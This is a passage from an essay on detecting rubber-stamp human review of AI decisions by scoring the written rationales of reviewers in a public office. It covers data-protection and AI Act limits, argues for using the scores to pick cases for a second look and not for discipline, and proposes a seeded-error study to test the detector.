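Workplace monitoring law limits what data an employer can collect and how it can use them, although the details vary by country. Under the GDPR, rationales, activity logs and scores that identify a reviewer are her personal data. The employer needs a lawful basis for using them, has to tell staff what it collects and why, and shouldn't collect more than it needs. This makes a log of opened documents easier to justify than a recording of every keystroke. In Germany, a works council also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' performance.

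The restrictions on solely automated decisions protect reviewers as well as applicants. An office that suspended a reviewer because of a score nobody had examined would be treating her much as Uber allegedly treated its drivers. The EU's AI Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance among its high-risk uses, so from December 2027 a detector that counts as AI under the Act may also need human oversight.

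### Second looks and discipline

A score is best used to choose which cases get a second look. In the example with 10% perfunctory reviews, the 1,600 flagged cases include 700 perfunctory ones, while 1,600 random cases would include only 160. A false flag means another twelve minutes of reading for the office, and the reviewer doesn't need to know about it.

The gain in corrected decisions is smaller. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, perfunctory reviewers catch none of its errors and engaged reviewers catch 90%. The flagged cases would then contain about 16 uncorrected wrong decisions, compared with about 6 in a random sample of the same size. Rereading all the flagged cases would take 320 hours, or 20 hours for each wrong decision. An office with less time could reread only high-stakes flagged cases, such as refusals that might leave someone homeless. It should also reread some unflagged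 cases at random, because the detector misses 300 perfunctory reviews and the office would otherwise never learn about them.

Disciplining individuals on the same scores would be much harder to defend. More than half of the flags in this example point to reviewers who did examine the case. Punishment would also give reviewers a strong reason to write reasons that suit the software, which would make the scores less useful for choosing cases. The office might also blame a reviewer for a workload that left her three minutes per file.

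*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining figures on oversight with a close review of individual cases, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. If an office suspects a reviewer, it should check how she handled seeded errors over several months and whether she opened the decisive documents, then ask her for an explanation.

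### A study that would settle the question

Four searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no study from 2025 or later that links the reasons people write when reviewing AI outputs to the errors they missed. The searches didn't cover medical databases or the wider web, so such a study may exist.

Two studies come fairly close to testing such a detector. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) collected 1,574 reasons from people who judged whether images offered as legal evidence were real or AI-generated. The researchers knew which images were real. When people called an image real, 14% of their reasons used stock phrases such as "textures look natural", compared with 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons. But the people were judging images, not an AI's recommendations. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) grouped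 forecasters by how they clicked through a website and compared the groups' written rationales. The group that seemed least diligent wrote the shortest rationales, but the evidence for a difference in length was weak (p ≈ 0.088 against one other group), and the group's spelling was no worse.

A better study could recruit 60 reviewers in twelve teams, covering both routine and complex cases and including many people who write in a second language. Each reviewer would see about 100 seeded errors over four months, in 3% of their cases. The researchers would copy these errors from mistakes the AI had really made and assign them at random, so that nobody got mostly easy ones. A separate team would intercept every seeded case before a decision reached an applicant.

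The researchers should score the rationales for the ten ordinary approvals before each seeded error, and test whether weak rationales predict a miss. They can't use the rationale for the seeded case as the predictor, because a reviewer who catches the error will override the AI and explain why, which reveals the catch. They would measure text reuse, overlap with the AI's text and details specific to the file. They would also record reading time, documents opened, workload and how often each reviewer rejected correct recommendations.

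The main analysis could use this model, with the plan fixed before data collection:

log-odds of a miss = a + b(x − m) + cm + d × difficulty + e × workload + u

Here x is the detector's score for the ten rationales, with higher scores for text that looks more perfunctory. The reviewer's average score is m, and u allows for other lasting differences between reviewers. If b is positive, a reviewer misses more errors when her text looks more perfunctory than usual for her. If c is positive, reviewers whose text generally looks more perfunctory miss more errors. The office needs b to decide when to take a second look and c to compare reviewers.

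These two results could easily differ. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than usual. But participants who generally rated themselves higher weren't more thorough than others.

The study would produce 6,000 seeded errors. If reviewers missed about 40% of them, the researchers could compare the fifth that followed the worst written reasons with the rest and estimate the difference in miss rates to within about 3 percentage points. The real margin would be somewhat wider because results from the same reviewer are correlated. The researchers should build the detector on data from some teams and test it on the others. They should then report its false positive rate for each group of staff, using the document logs and blind second reviews to identify engaged reviews.

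Finally, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that software scores their text, and continue for another four months. Suppose that reviewers at first miss 55% of errors after writing the worst-scoring text and 36% otherwise. If that gap persisted in the informed teams, an office could use the detector openly to choose cases. If the gap disappeared in those teams, the detector would work only on people who didn't know about it, which would make it very hard to use lawfully. If the text predicted nothing beyond what reading time and opened documents did, the office could use the logs instead of scoring the rationales.
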